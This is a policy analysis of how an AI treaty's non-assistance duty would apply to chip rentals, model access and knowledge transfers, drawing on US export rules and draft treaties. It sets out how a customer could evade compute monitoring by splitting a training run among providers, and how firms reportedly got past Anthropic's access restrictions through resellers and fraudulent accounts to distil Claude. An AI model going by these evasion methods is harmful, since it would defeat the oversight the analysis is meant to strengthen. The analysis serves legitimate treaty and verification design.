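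For training a model, renting chips works about as well as owning them, but the supplier keeps control only if it rents them out. A provider supplies its service hour by hour and can cut the customer off at any moment, whereas a buyer may use a chip for years or resell it.

### From the first cloud opinions to the 2025 guidance

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security answered questions about cloud computing, including whether a provider must ask about its customers' nationality. It advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. If a customer uses the rented machines to send controlled technology abroad, the provider is not the exporter (DeButts 2014).

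The bureau built on this advice twice. In 2011, according to Burns (2013), it concluded that a provider's foreign computer staff raise no export problem because the provider isn't an exporter. In 2014, it applied the same reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading it.

This advice became valuable to Chinese developers after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. A year later the bureau extended the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent, even if they receive the chips in another country, as Greenberg Traurig describes. But a cloud company in Singapore with no Chinese parent could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

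The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips a company could acquire. A customer could have received roughly 1,700 a year without a licence, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule also controlled model weights, so a foreign customer who rented chips for a training run of 10^26 operations might have needed a licence to transfer the finished model to its home country. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to JD Supra, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it and deleted the category for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

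When it shelved the rule, the bureau also issued the guidance that limits what US persons may do to help train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the same guidance, a company may need a licence to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will train such a model for a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo. A provider that already has the chips may need a licence to start using them for such a model. The guidance interprets older rules on weapons and military intelligence, which still apply. The guidance did not stop a provider from renting out chips for an ordinary commercial model.

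### Rented chips in South-East Asia

Chinese companies had been using American cloud services to access restricted chips since at least 2023, according to *Безоблачно*, a report by the Russian trade site ServerNews. In 2024 the press found that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle, an American cloud company.

Much of the business then moved to South-East Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. In autumn 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a deal worth about $100 million. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish account of the case, adds that the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding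 the Chinese customer. Other reports from the same period said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main language models in rented data centres in the region. In March 2026 the *Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had bought almost $2 billion of Nvidia products. American investigators suspect it of also sending chips on to China, which would be smuggling rather than renting. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia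 stopped selling to the company the next month. American agents and Singaporean police later inspected its sites, and the Justice Department took over the criminal inquiry.

The figures for the rentals come mostly from journalists, not court records. The bureau's published advice gave the Chinese companies and their suppliers reason to think that renting was lawful.

### Congress and the November 2026 rule

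On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security license remote access to controlled items, as it licenses exports. Remote access is a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a location other than the item's, according to the official summary on Congress Docket. The bureau could impose controls where that use might pose a serious risk to American national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie.

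Two senators had introduced their own version in December 2025. IAPS criticised that text in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that the Senate had not passed the bill as of mid-November 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

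Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre provides companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries with computing power of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 334 of the newer B200s would exceed the threshold.

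Under the rule, a data centre that bought its chips lawfully still needs a licence if it later starts renting out more than the threshold amount to such companies, even if someone else imported the chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Centres already renting out that much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social-media users.

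The bureau also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023. It now interprets the older ban on supplying chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent as covering any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It has invited violators to report themselves. Earlier in 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it had told genuine data-centre operators that they need not stop using their chips until further notice. Nvidia now refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

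Lawyers doubt that the bureau has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to control rentals. The 2009 advice still describes cloud computing in general, but advanced AI chips abroad are now a large and legally uncertain exception.

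The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have never left the country. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to rent a thousand chips in Virginia than in Malaysia. The illustrative clause applies wherever the chips are located, because a state can assist a foreign developer as well with chips on its own soil as with chips abroad.

### Britain and the European Union

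British guidance on the cloud mostly covers who counts as the exporter when a company stores a controlled design on a server and a colleague opens it abroad, rather than the renting of compute. According to *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, last updated in March 2021, the server's location does not matter. A transfer takes place when someone overseas gains access to the controlled technology, and the owner of the technology is responsible, not the company that runs the server.

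The guidance is of little help with rented compute, because the customer brings its own technology. Under the guidance, someone abroad can even upload controlled technology to a British server and later retrieve it without needing a British export licence.

European Union law has the same focus. Under the 2021 dual-use regulation, a company exports technology if it makes listed technology available electronically to someone outside the Union. A lawyer could argue that renting out chips is technical assistance under the regulation, but even then a provider would not need a licence to rent chips for a civilian training run, just as an adviser would not need one to give advice on it.

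### A training run for about a million dollars

Suppose the treaty bans training runs of 10^24 operations or more, a limit one draft agreement proposes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need a billion seconds, or about 278,000 hours, to finish the smallest prohibited run. A thousand such chips would need about 278 hours, or under 12 days.

The assumed speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip is realistic for a B200 but too high for an H100. The performance figures in the American rule imply a peak speed, with 16-bit numbers, of about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second for an H100 and 2.25 × 10^15 for a B200. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for one another, and Meta achieved roughly 40 per cent of peak speed when it trained Llama 3 on H100s. A B200 would need about 44 per cent to reach the assumed speed. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent would take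 about 29 days.

Cloud companies advertised B200s at roughly $3 to $6 an hour in 2025, and the largest providers charged more. At those prices the run would cost $0.8 million to $1.7 million, excluding failed attempts, staff and data. INF Tech's reported 2,300 chips could finish it in about five days.

The American threshold would not prevent this run. A data centre could rent 333 B200s to Chinese customers without crossing it, and those chips could complete 10^24 operations in 35 days and about 10^25 in a year. The rule limits how much computing power is available at one time, whereas the treaty would limit the total that goes into a model. A government that relied on the American rule to carry out the treaty would therefore miss customers who use fewer chips for longer.

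A provider renting out 1,000 chips knows the customer's billing name, the number and type of chips, and the length of the rental. It can also see that the customer wants all the chips close together with fast links between them, which training requires and most other work does not. Steady power use and constant traffic among the chips over many days also suggest a single large training run.

A compute provider usually cannot see the customer's code or data, and its measurements don't settle whether a training run is prohibited. In 278 hours, 1,000 B200s can perform at most 2.25 × 10^24 operations. The run meets the limit if the customer's software reaches 44 per cent of that peak, but not if it reaches 35 per cent. The customer could also be training ten smaller models, each of them lawful. The provider could resolve most of the doubt by asking for the number of parameters and training tokens,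 which a consultant can use to estimate the size of a run.

A customer who wants to hide the run can divide it among several providers. The customer might rent 250 chips from one provider for about 12 days, save the partly trained model as a file, and continue with another provider. After about 46 days, four providers have completed the run, and each has supplied only a quarter of the limit. This takes no special skill, because engineers routinely save their progress and restart from it.

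Training at several providers at once is harder, since chips in different cities exchange updates much more slowly than chips in one building. Developers have reduced this problem by letting each group of chips work alone for longer between updates. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents. By the same rule of thumb a consultant would use, that run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, a seventeenth of the limit. Others have since trained larger models this way.

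### Renting under the two readings

If a state-owned company rents out chips on the government's instructions, the state itself is renting them out. The rental plainly contributes to the customer's run, even if the customer could have gone elsewhere, and providing only a quarter of the compute is still a significant contribution. Nearly every case is therefore decided by the mental element, meaning what the state knew or intended.

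| Rental to a developer whose run is in fact prohibited | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 12 days, purpose unknown | Lawful | Lawful |
| A quarter of the job, other providers unknown | Lawful | Lawful |
| Purpose and size known, normal price | Breach | Lawful, unless the aim is to support the run |
| Provider learns the truth on day five and continues | Breach from that day | Lawful, unless the aim is to support the run |
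| Government reserves scarce chips so that the run can finish | Breach | Breach |

A compute provider, like a power company with a dedicated line to a warhead plant, may not care what its customer does with the service. The narrow reading would therefore permit most commercial rentals for prohibited runs, even when a run depends entirely on the rented compute. This is a serious weakness in a treaty that measures breaches in compute.

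Knowledge is easier to prove for a rental than for a published paper or a doctoral place. The provider has a contract with a named customer and records of how much computing power it supplied and when. If it keeps supplying computing power after a government warning, the records show that it did so knowingly. It also cannot argue, as a chip seller could, that it was too late to withdraw its help.

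A private provider's knowledge is not automatically attributed to the government. The Megaspeed case suggests how a dispute over the government's own knowledge might go. Commerce officials had suspicions rather than knowledge in 2024, and may have needed the records and inspections to confirm them. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times. Under the clause, a wish to protect diplomatic relations would not excuse a government that knowingly authorised a shipment to a prohibited project. If the government only failed to step in, the result would depend on whether the clause covers omissions.

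### What a duty to check customers would add

On either reading, a provider that asks no questions is usually safe, because the clause does not require anyone to look for the facts. A treaty could close this gap by separately requiring each state to make its cloud companies identify large customers.

The November 2026 rule is a working model, though it puts the duty on chip sellers. A seller must obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone from an embargoed country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. Under the ICRC's test, by contrast, a supplier's ignorance is a defence.

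The bureau also expects sellers to consider whom their customers are working for. According to Holland & Knight, the rule covers a data centre whose customer is not from an embargoed country but trains models for a company that is. An AI treaty would need a similar provision, since a developer planning a prohibited training run could easily rent through a new company in a third country. A separate American rule from January 2026, on sales of certain AI chips to China, requires the buyers to screen their users and prevent unauthorised remote access.

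Customer checks do not help much if the provider already knows its customer. The Indonesian operator in the INF Tech case reportedly bought its chips with INF Tech in mind, so it would have learned nothing new from a check. The Indonesian government might still have learned something from a report. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and notify the department when those customers trained certain large models. The proposal relied partly on an executive order on AI that Trump revoked a year later.

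Reporting would also help detect runs divided among providers. If a run is split among four providers, none of them can recognise it alone, but an office that received reports of all four rentals could notice the same customer, or four companies with the same owner, renting 250 chips one after another. It could do so only if the reporting threshold were well below the treaty's limit. With a limit as low as 10^24, that would mean reporting rentals of a few hundred thousand dollars, including legitimate rentals by many universities and start-ups.

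On the broad reading, a state that collected such reports without reading them would struggle to defend itself if one described a prohibited run. Some governments might therefore prefer not to collect them, which is a good reason for the treaty to make collection compulsory. The drawback is that ordinary customers would have to disclose commercial plans, and some would move to providers in countries outside the treaty.

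### Selling access to a model

A company can also rent out a finished model, charging customers to send it questions over the internet and receive its answers. Most customers use the answers in their own work, but a rival developer can collect them and train its own model to answer the same way, a technique called distillation.

Distillation does not need an enormous number of examples. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that the company taught smaller models to reason by training them on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's own output. These models became much better at mathematics and programming, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build R1.

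In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it had also refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the three companies got around this through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts, and it identified them from the accounts' technical details and request patterns.

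Anthropic competes with all three companies and favours tighter chip controls, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to those companies. Its figures also do not show how much the Chinese models gained. DeepSeek's alleged share is less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for its own small models, so it may have mattered little. MiniMax plausibly benefited substantially, because its alleged share is much larger.

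A state-owned company might sell access to its model to a foreign developer that uses the answers in a prohibited run. If the developer uses false accounts to hide its identity and the company doesn't know what is happening, the company's government has not breached the clause on either reading. If the company discovers who the customer is and what it is collecting, but keeps selling because the account is profitable, this is lawful on the narrow reading but probably a breach on the broad one, provided the answers are numerous enough to improve the developer's model noticeably. It would be a breach on both readings if the government had the company supply the answers in order to help an ally's prohibited run.

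A model provider has better evidence of a customer's purpose than a company that rents out chips. It can read the questions and answers, unless it has promised customers that it won't keep them, while the chip owner sees little more than how heavily the chips are used. But each question may look innocent, and only the pattern across thousands of accounts reveals the purpose. A duty to verify names would have done little against the accounts that Anthropic described, so providers would also have to monitor how customers use the model, which intrudes on the privacy of all of them.

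The November 2026 rule may cover some of these sales. Holland & Knight reports that the rule extends to a data centre abroad whose customer provides AI models to a company from an embargoed country. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore need a licence if a Singaporean firm rents its chips to run a model and sells the answers to a Chinese company, provided enough computing power is involved. The rule does not cover an American company that sells the same answers from chips in the United States.

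A stronger model's answers, like a published method that saves computation, may let a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer than 10^24 operations. Selling the developer those answers would then be lawful on both readings.

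## Detecting and proving transfers of knowledge

A cloud company that rents out chips has a contract, a customer's name and a record of the hours used, but when an engineer explains a training method over dinner, the only evidence is what the people at the table remember. Héau and Brockmann (2024) point out in *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* that customs officials cannot inspect intangible items before they arrive, because the items pass through no checkpoint.

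To prove an illegal transfer, an investigator must establish what the sender passed on, who received it and whether the law controlled it. A machine tool itself provides most of this evidence, but for advice the evidence must come from emails, server logs, travel records and the memories of people who may all have wanted the transfer to happen. To prove that a government breached the illustrative clause, its accusers would also have to show what its officials knew.

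The significance of a transfer may become clear only years later. One of Stewart's case studies is the Iraqi biologist Rihab Taha. She finished a doctorate in Britain in 1984 and went home to work on biological weapons, but Iraq did not admit to having an offensive programme until 1995.

Many researchers also do not know that they are exporters. In 2007 the University of Massachusetts Lowell sent Pakistan's space agency about $204,000 worth of equipment for studying the upper atmosphere. The equipment was not on the American control list, but the agency was on the Entity List, so the university needed a licence. It would probably have got one. Scott, Peel and colleagues (2020), in *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers from Universities and Research Institutes*, assume that the university shared the common misconception that unlisted goods never need a licence.

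### Fourteen cases from universities and institutes

The catalogue, which King's College London published, describes 14 cases. It gives no totals, but sorting the cases by what mainly moved produces this result:

| What mainly moved | Cases | How the matter came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 4 | A lecturer noticed his own university's mistake; the press reported on a Norwegian institute; Ron Fouchier announced his flu research; customs officers searched an engineer's bags | Prison for the engineer, a licence for Fouchier, and no reported penalty in the other two |
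| Teaching or joint research | 5 | UN experts (two cases), the press, Norway's security police, and a British review before the work began | Norway expelled two researchers; some students changed subject |
| Data and training together | 1 | Customs agents copied papers in J. Reece Roth's luggage | Prison |
| Goods | 4 | An undercover operation in one case; the other three were American enforcement actions | Prison in two cases, a suspended fine of $100,000, and a suspect whom France released in a prisoner swap |

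Ten of the 14 cases therefore mainly involved knowledge. The compilers chose cases they thought universities could learn from, so that share does not measure how often each kind of transfer happens. Several cases involved no proven breach, and the catalogue cannot include transfers that nobody noticed.

Apart from the three enforcement actions, the catalogue contains 11 cases. Journalists or UN experts exposed four of them, and customs, undercover agents or the security police uncovered another four. In the last three, the institution or researcher was open about the matter from the start or soon afterwards. As far as the catalogue shows, none of the 11 began with a routine audit or an informer. Roth's former student gave prosecutors emails and journal entries, but only after he had been caught and hoped to avoid further charges.

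Customs officers found transferred knowledge only when someone carried it in recorded form. In 2013 Yu Long, a Chinese citizen and an engineer at the research centre of the American defence contractor United Technologies, applied for posts at Chinese state institutes. He emailed one of them several documents as samples of his work, including one marked as export-controlled. The next year he took a company hard drive to China. When he returned in August 2014, officers searched his bags and found $10,000 in undeclared cash and papers for a new Chinese company. They arrested him about three months later at Newark airport, as he was returning to China with documents on titanium for military aircraft. By then he had already sent the first samples and used the hard drive in China. He had also taken his employer's training and signed its export-control forms.

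Server logs are better evidence of a transfer than people's memories, but they don't always identify the recipient. In November 2009 media staff at the Georgia Institute of Technology put a restricted course on infrared weapon sights on an open web server. In the 15 days before the lecturer noticed, users in 36 countries, including China, Pakistan and Iran, viewed the material 676 times. The university traced most of the addresses in North America, South America, Western Europe and Australia. It could not do so in China and Iran, where large blocks of addresses tend to be registered to the government, so it knew that someone there had opened the slides but not who. The university took six months to tell the State Department.

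The hardest case to judge came from Norway. In January 2015 the government expelled Hu Xiaoxiang, a Chinese doctoral student at the University of Agder, and his supervisor Hamid Reza Karimi, a German-Iranian professor. The security police had become suspicious of papers the two had co-written on controlling hypersonic vehicles, which the police said had purely military uses. That September an Oslo court overturned both expulsions. It doubted that Hu had been part of a military project when the government expelled him, and found that he could not have learned about such vehicles in Norway. The state won its appeal against Karimi, but much of its evidence stayed secret.

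Hu later published from a Chinese air force college. According to the researcher Alex Joske, a Chinese missile research centre reported on its website that Hu had won an award for his thesis on hypersonic aircraft, and later described him as a lecturer there. This supports the police's suspicion about whom he worked for, but it does not show that he learned anything useful in Norway, since he had started publishing on the subject before he arrived. A party that accused Norway of assisting China's missile programme would need evidence of what he learned in Norway to show a significant contribution.

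Four of the 14 cases in the catalogue led to prison sentences, all in the United States. The sentences ranged from 14 months to just over five years, the longest given to the engineer Yi-Chi Shih in 2021 over the export of military-grade chips. Two of the four cases concerned goods. In the other two, investigators had papers or files that the defendants had carried or emailed. Nobody went to prison for conversation or teaching alone, which convey the most tacit knowledge.

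Since 2010 Britain has funded civil nuclear research with Indian institutes that also work on India's weapons. By 2020, 27 projects had started. Export officials had examined each one beforehand and decided that none needed a licence. Several projects used Indian experiments to test British computer models of reactors, so officials had to consider whether testing a model is "required" for building a reactor part. They could at least ask the researchers what they planned, which is much easier than reconstructing a collaboration afterwards.

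### What American reviewers found

The United States has the most experience with licensing knowledge inside its borders, but official reviewers have repeatedly found that it cannot tell how well the system works. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Commerce Department had approved 822 deemed-export applications and rejected three in fiscal year 2001. That year the immigration service approved more than 300,000 petitions for skilled-worker visas. Most of those workers would not have needed a deemed-export licence, but nobody knew how many did.

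The department had screened thousands of visa applications from abroad and identified 160 possible cases, but GAO found that it had no system for tracking what happened to them. It had also skipped foreigners already in the country who were changing to a work visa. It attached security conditions to almost every licence but did not regularly check whether companies followed them.

In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general warned that the controls might not stop sensitive technology from reaching foreigners. He recommended judging people by their country of birth, so that a Chinese-born Canadian would count as Chinese, and widening the definition of technology for the "use" of equipment. The department asked for comments in 2005 and received hundreds, many of them hostile. It dropped both ideas in 2006. In 2011 GAO reported that the department had sharply cut its screening of visa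 applications since 2001 and had fined little more than a dozen companies for unlicensed releases in six years.

In a 2020 review of nine universities, GAO found that their compliance work was most often weak in risk assessment, training, internal audits and written manuals, and that government guidance suited companies better than universities. In 2022 it urged enforcement agencies to make better use of their information about risk when choosing which universities to visit. Deemed-export applications have stayed in the hundreds or low thousands a year, a small part of the tens of thousands of licence applications that the Commerce Department handles.

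Licensing may still have been useful in 2001 despite the very low rejection rate, since a company with a doubtful case may not apply and officials can impose conditions on those that do. But licensing figures cover only those who applied. An AI treaty that relied on licences would produce the same kind of figures, from which other parties would learn little about the transfers that worried them.

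### Records and self-regulation

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on best practices for intangible transfers in 2006. Under these, governments should define in law what an intangible export is and when it takes place, and identify the companies and universities that hold controlled technology. Exporters should keep records of what they transferred under licence, when and to whom, and governments should inspect those records, train investigators, lawfully monitor suspected offenders and punish violations.

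The advice is sensible but not binding, and governments have followed it in different ways. Bromley and Maletta compared practice within the European Union in 2018 and found that member states differed over whether particular software or technology was controlled at all, and over how the rules applied to cloud storage, teaching foreigners and scientific publication. Even where governments agreed on the rules, officials and companies struggled to decide whether a particular manual contained information "required" for a listed item.

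Complying fully can mean recording every email that contains controlled technology and every upload to a server. A speaker may have to check the nationality of everyone in the audience. Because unauthorised transfers can leave little trace, the authorities depend on companies and researchers to know the rules and police themselves. Stewart had concluded two years earlier that traditional export controls played an important role but were not sufficient for intangible transfers.

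Self-regulation works best when the exporter has something to lose. In one of Héau and Brockmann's cases, Jonathan Soong sold aeronautics software to a Chinese university through an intermediary. His employer, a NASA contractor, investigated and reported the matter, and the US Justice Department declined to prosecute the employer. Treaty parties could similarly treat a breach that a government discovers and reports itself more leniently than one it hides, though this would do little about a government that wants the transfer to succeed.

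### Checking a ban on research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would need much stronger verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban research that materially advances towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban.

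Under Article IX of the draft, each party would set up a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of forbidden discoveries made by accident. An international body would develop ways to check that these agencies were doing their job. It could arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview researchers who used to work on banned topics, monitor where those researchers were employed, and place auditors inside organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. The version of Article IX on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also provides for monitoring researchers' whereabouts.

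The draft lets a researcher's home government oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but this oversight could also frighten the researcher. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many Iraqi scientists refused to see UN inspectors without an official or a tape recorder in the room, and the inspectors could not tell whether the scientists were hiding something or were afraid of their own government.

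The draft's precedent for employment monitoring is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. It paid for research projects, so scientists had a reason to stay in contact. AI researchers who were monitored but offered nothing in return would probably give less reliable answers, especially since a ban would have ended many of their careers.

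Article X would require parties to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and would void contracts that forbid reporting violations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such provision. Whistleblowers could give first-hand accounts of who knew what, which customs officers cannot. They would be most useful in projects with many employees, some of whom might fear the technology themselves.

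The draft also allows inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country. But each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory, even after a tip. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft does let both countries run their own intelligence operations to check compliance.

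### Whether the experts are few

MIRI's scheme depends on the number of people to watch. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors to six leading models or their technical reports and got 2,708. They rounded the total for top AI companies up to about 5,000 because some, such as Anthropic and xAI, publish too little to count. They think only hundreds of these people are critical, and cite David Luan, then head of a research laboratory at Amazon, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget.

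Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take about 20 interviews every working day, which two large governments could manage. That estimate fits the number of people who can run a very large training run. It fits a research ban less well, because small teams with a few chips can discover many algorithmic improvements. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and interviewing that many people once a year would take some 280 interviews every working day. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

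AI systems are changing these numbers. According to the draft's commentary, existing systems did not obviously seem able, as of August 2025, to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) offer an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

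People therefore still matter, particularly for choosing what to study and recognising a bad result. But if agents do more of the engineering, a secret project needs fewer staff, so fewer people can report it or give it away in an interview. Agents may also help people outside the 5,000 do work that once took an expert. Both changes would weaken a scheme that relies on watching specialists.

By contrast, an AI agent runs on chips and usually logs its work. A log of its instructions and results would be far better evidence of banned research than an interview, if inspectors could obtain it. The draft already puts inspectors in large data centres, but people may still use existing AI systems there, and Scher and colleagues concede that dangerous use of an existing model is much harder to spot than the training of a new one. Outside the monitored centres, anyone may keep up to 16 of Nvidia's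 H100 chips. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B runs on one of them, so a small team could run several copies unmonitored. Such a team could do small experiments but not train a frontier model.

### Acting after the fact

Since officials rarely see a transfer as it happens, they would mostly enforce a non-assistance duty after the fact. Prison or sanctions cannot remove the knowledge from the recipient, but they can deter others, mainly people and institutions whose work and reputations are in countries that prosecute. A helper who moves permanently to the recipient's country, or whose own government sent him, has much less to fear.

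Discovering a transfer late may still leave time to enforce the treaty. A foreign developer that has hired a consultant must also obtain thousands of chips and run them for weeks, so inspectors who learn of the consulting within a month can still look for the chips. A paper gives them less time, because the developer may need only days to adopt its method. The duty is therefore easier to enforce against long relationships, such as a placement or a contract, which produce messages, payments and travel. Even then, enforcement can be slow. Allen Ho recruited American nuclear experts for almost two decades before prosecutors charged him.

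Proof against a government is harder to obtain than proof against an individual, because the decisive evidence is usually a memorandum inside a ministry or an intelligence report that the accuser will not show. Norway could persuade its own appeal court while keeping its evidence secret, but other treaty parties would have no judge to examine such evidence for them. Some would also suspect the accuser of wanting to block a commercial rival.

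A government can make proof easier by giving the other government specific information about a transfer and asking it to respond. A ministry that has received the names of the consultant, the client and the project can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. The accusing government can then prove that officials knowingly gave any later help, without establishing what anyone said on earlier calls.

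## How an AI treaty could word the duty

The illustrative clause does not specify what a government must know, but drafters of a real treaty could state how much an accuser has to prove. Two published drafts, both by people who want governments to halt the most powerful AI, have very different rules on helping others.

### A draft that bans the research

Scher and colleagues model MIRI's draft agreement on the NPT. In their commentary on Article I, they conclude that the NPT's promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" others would be too weak, because one superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Under their Article I, each party must not develop superintelligence, must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and must not "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance towards it. Each party must also assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable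 measures against development in countries outside the agreement. *Article I* on the website of If Anyone Builds It, the book that inspired the draft, contains the same duties.

The word "permit" fills a gap that Egypt saw in the NPT. If a government knew that a private consultant was helping a prohibited project and let her continue, it would breach the duty by permitting her help, even if her conduct did not count as the state's own.

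The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, so the draft relies on three limits on training computation:

- Above 10^22 operations, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list.
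- Above 10^23 operations, nobody may further train a model that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10^24 operations, the draft bans training altogether, although its technical body may authorise exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

At the speed and prices assumed for the thousand-chip rental, a run of 10^22 operations would take under three hours and cost roughly $8,000 to $17,000. Many university projects would therefore need the inspectors' approval. But the inspectors could catch a customer who split a prohibited run among four cloud companies, since each quarter would be 25 times the size that requires approval. This would work only if all four companies were in countries that had joined the treaty.

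The non-assistance duty in Article VIII of the draft forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research". The article lists ways of doing so, including funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, facilitating collaboration and providing controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues explain that they made the list long to cover work split between countries, as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

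The draft drops "induce" from the NPT's verbs and adds "share". A state can share a method without choosing a recipient, even if no prohibited project exists, so publishing prohibited research is itself a breach. The state could not defend itself by showing that it knew of nobody who would misuse the paper.

The technical body's research division decides which research is prohibited and which is "controlled", meaning that governments must monitor it and make it available for review. Both categories come from a list of restricted research. The list includes training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose models or "dramatically reduce" the computation they need, methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, is unrestricted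 if it does not advance general abilities.

The university team's method for halving the computation is a borderline case under this wording, because the division might or might not call a halving dramatic. *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It is much stricter. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, and it has no paragraph protecting applied research. It would cover a paper showing how to make such a model answer questions five per cent faster.

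Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They consider it necessary because better methods keep reducing the computation that training needs. If that computation kept falling about threefold a year, a run of 10^22 operations would match today's runs of 10^24 in a little over four years. Hardly anyone could monitor runs that small, and governments would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. The argument is sound if the trend lasts, but it supports controls on large efficiency gains much more strongly than a ban on every small one.

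The draft is less clear about help with training runs, because Article VIII forbids assisting *research*. Suppose a consultant fixes a failing foreign run of 10^25 operations using only well-known methods, and so shares no prohibited research. The case against allowing her work would have to rest on Article I, which bans permitting activities that materially advance towards superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", but Article IV describes only training within a party's own jurisdiction. The better interpretation is that her government would breach the agreement by allowing the work, since the agreement exists to prevent such runs, but a government that wanted to allow it could argue otherwise.

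The draft allows providers to rent compute to outsiders if the customer stays within the limits. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that had not joined, but Scher and colleagues note that those countries could still rent chips inside member states. They treat a ban on remote access, or on outsiders' use of AI models over the internet, as a further step that parties could take. The draft relies instead on monitoring the chips. For example, inspectors might limit the speed of the connections between chips so that customers can run existing models but cannot train large new ones. If that works, the provider's knowledge of its customer matters much less.

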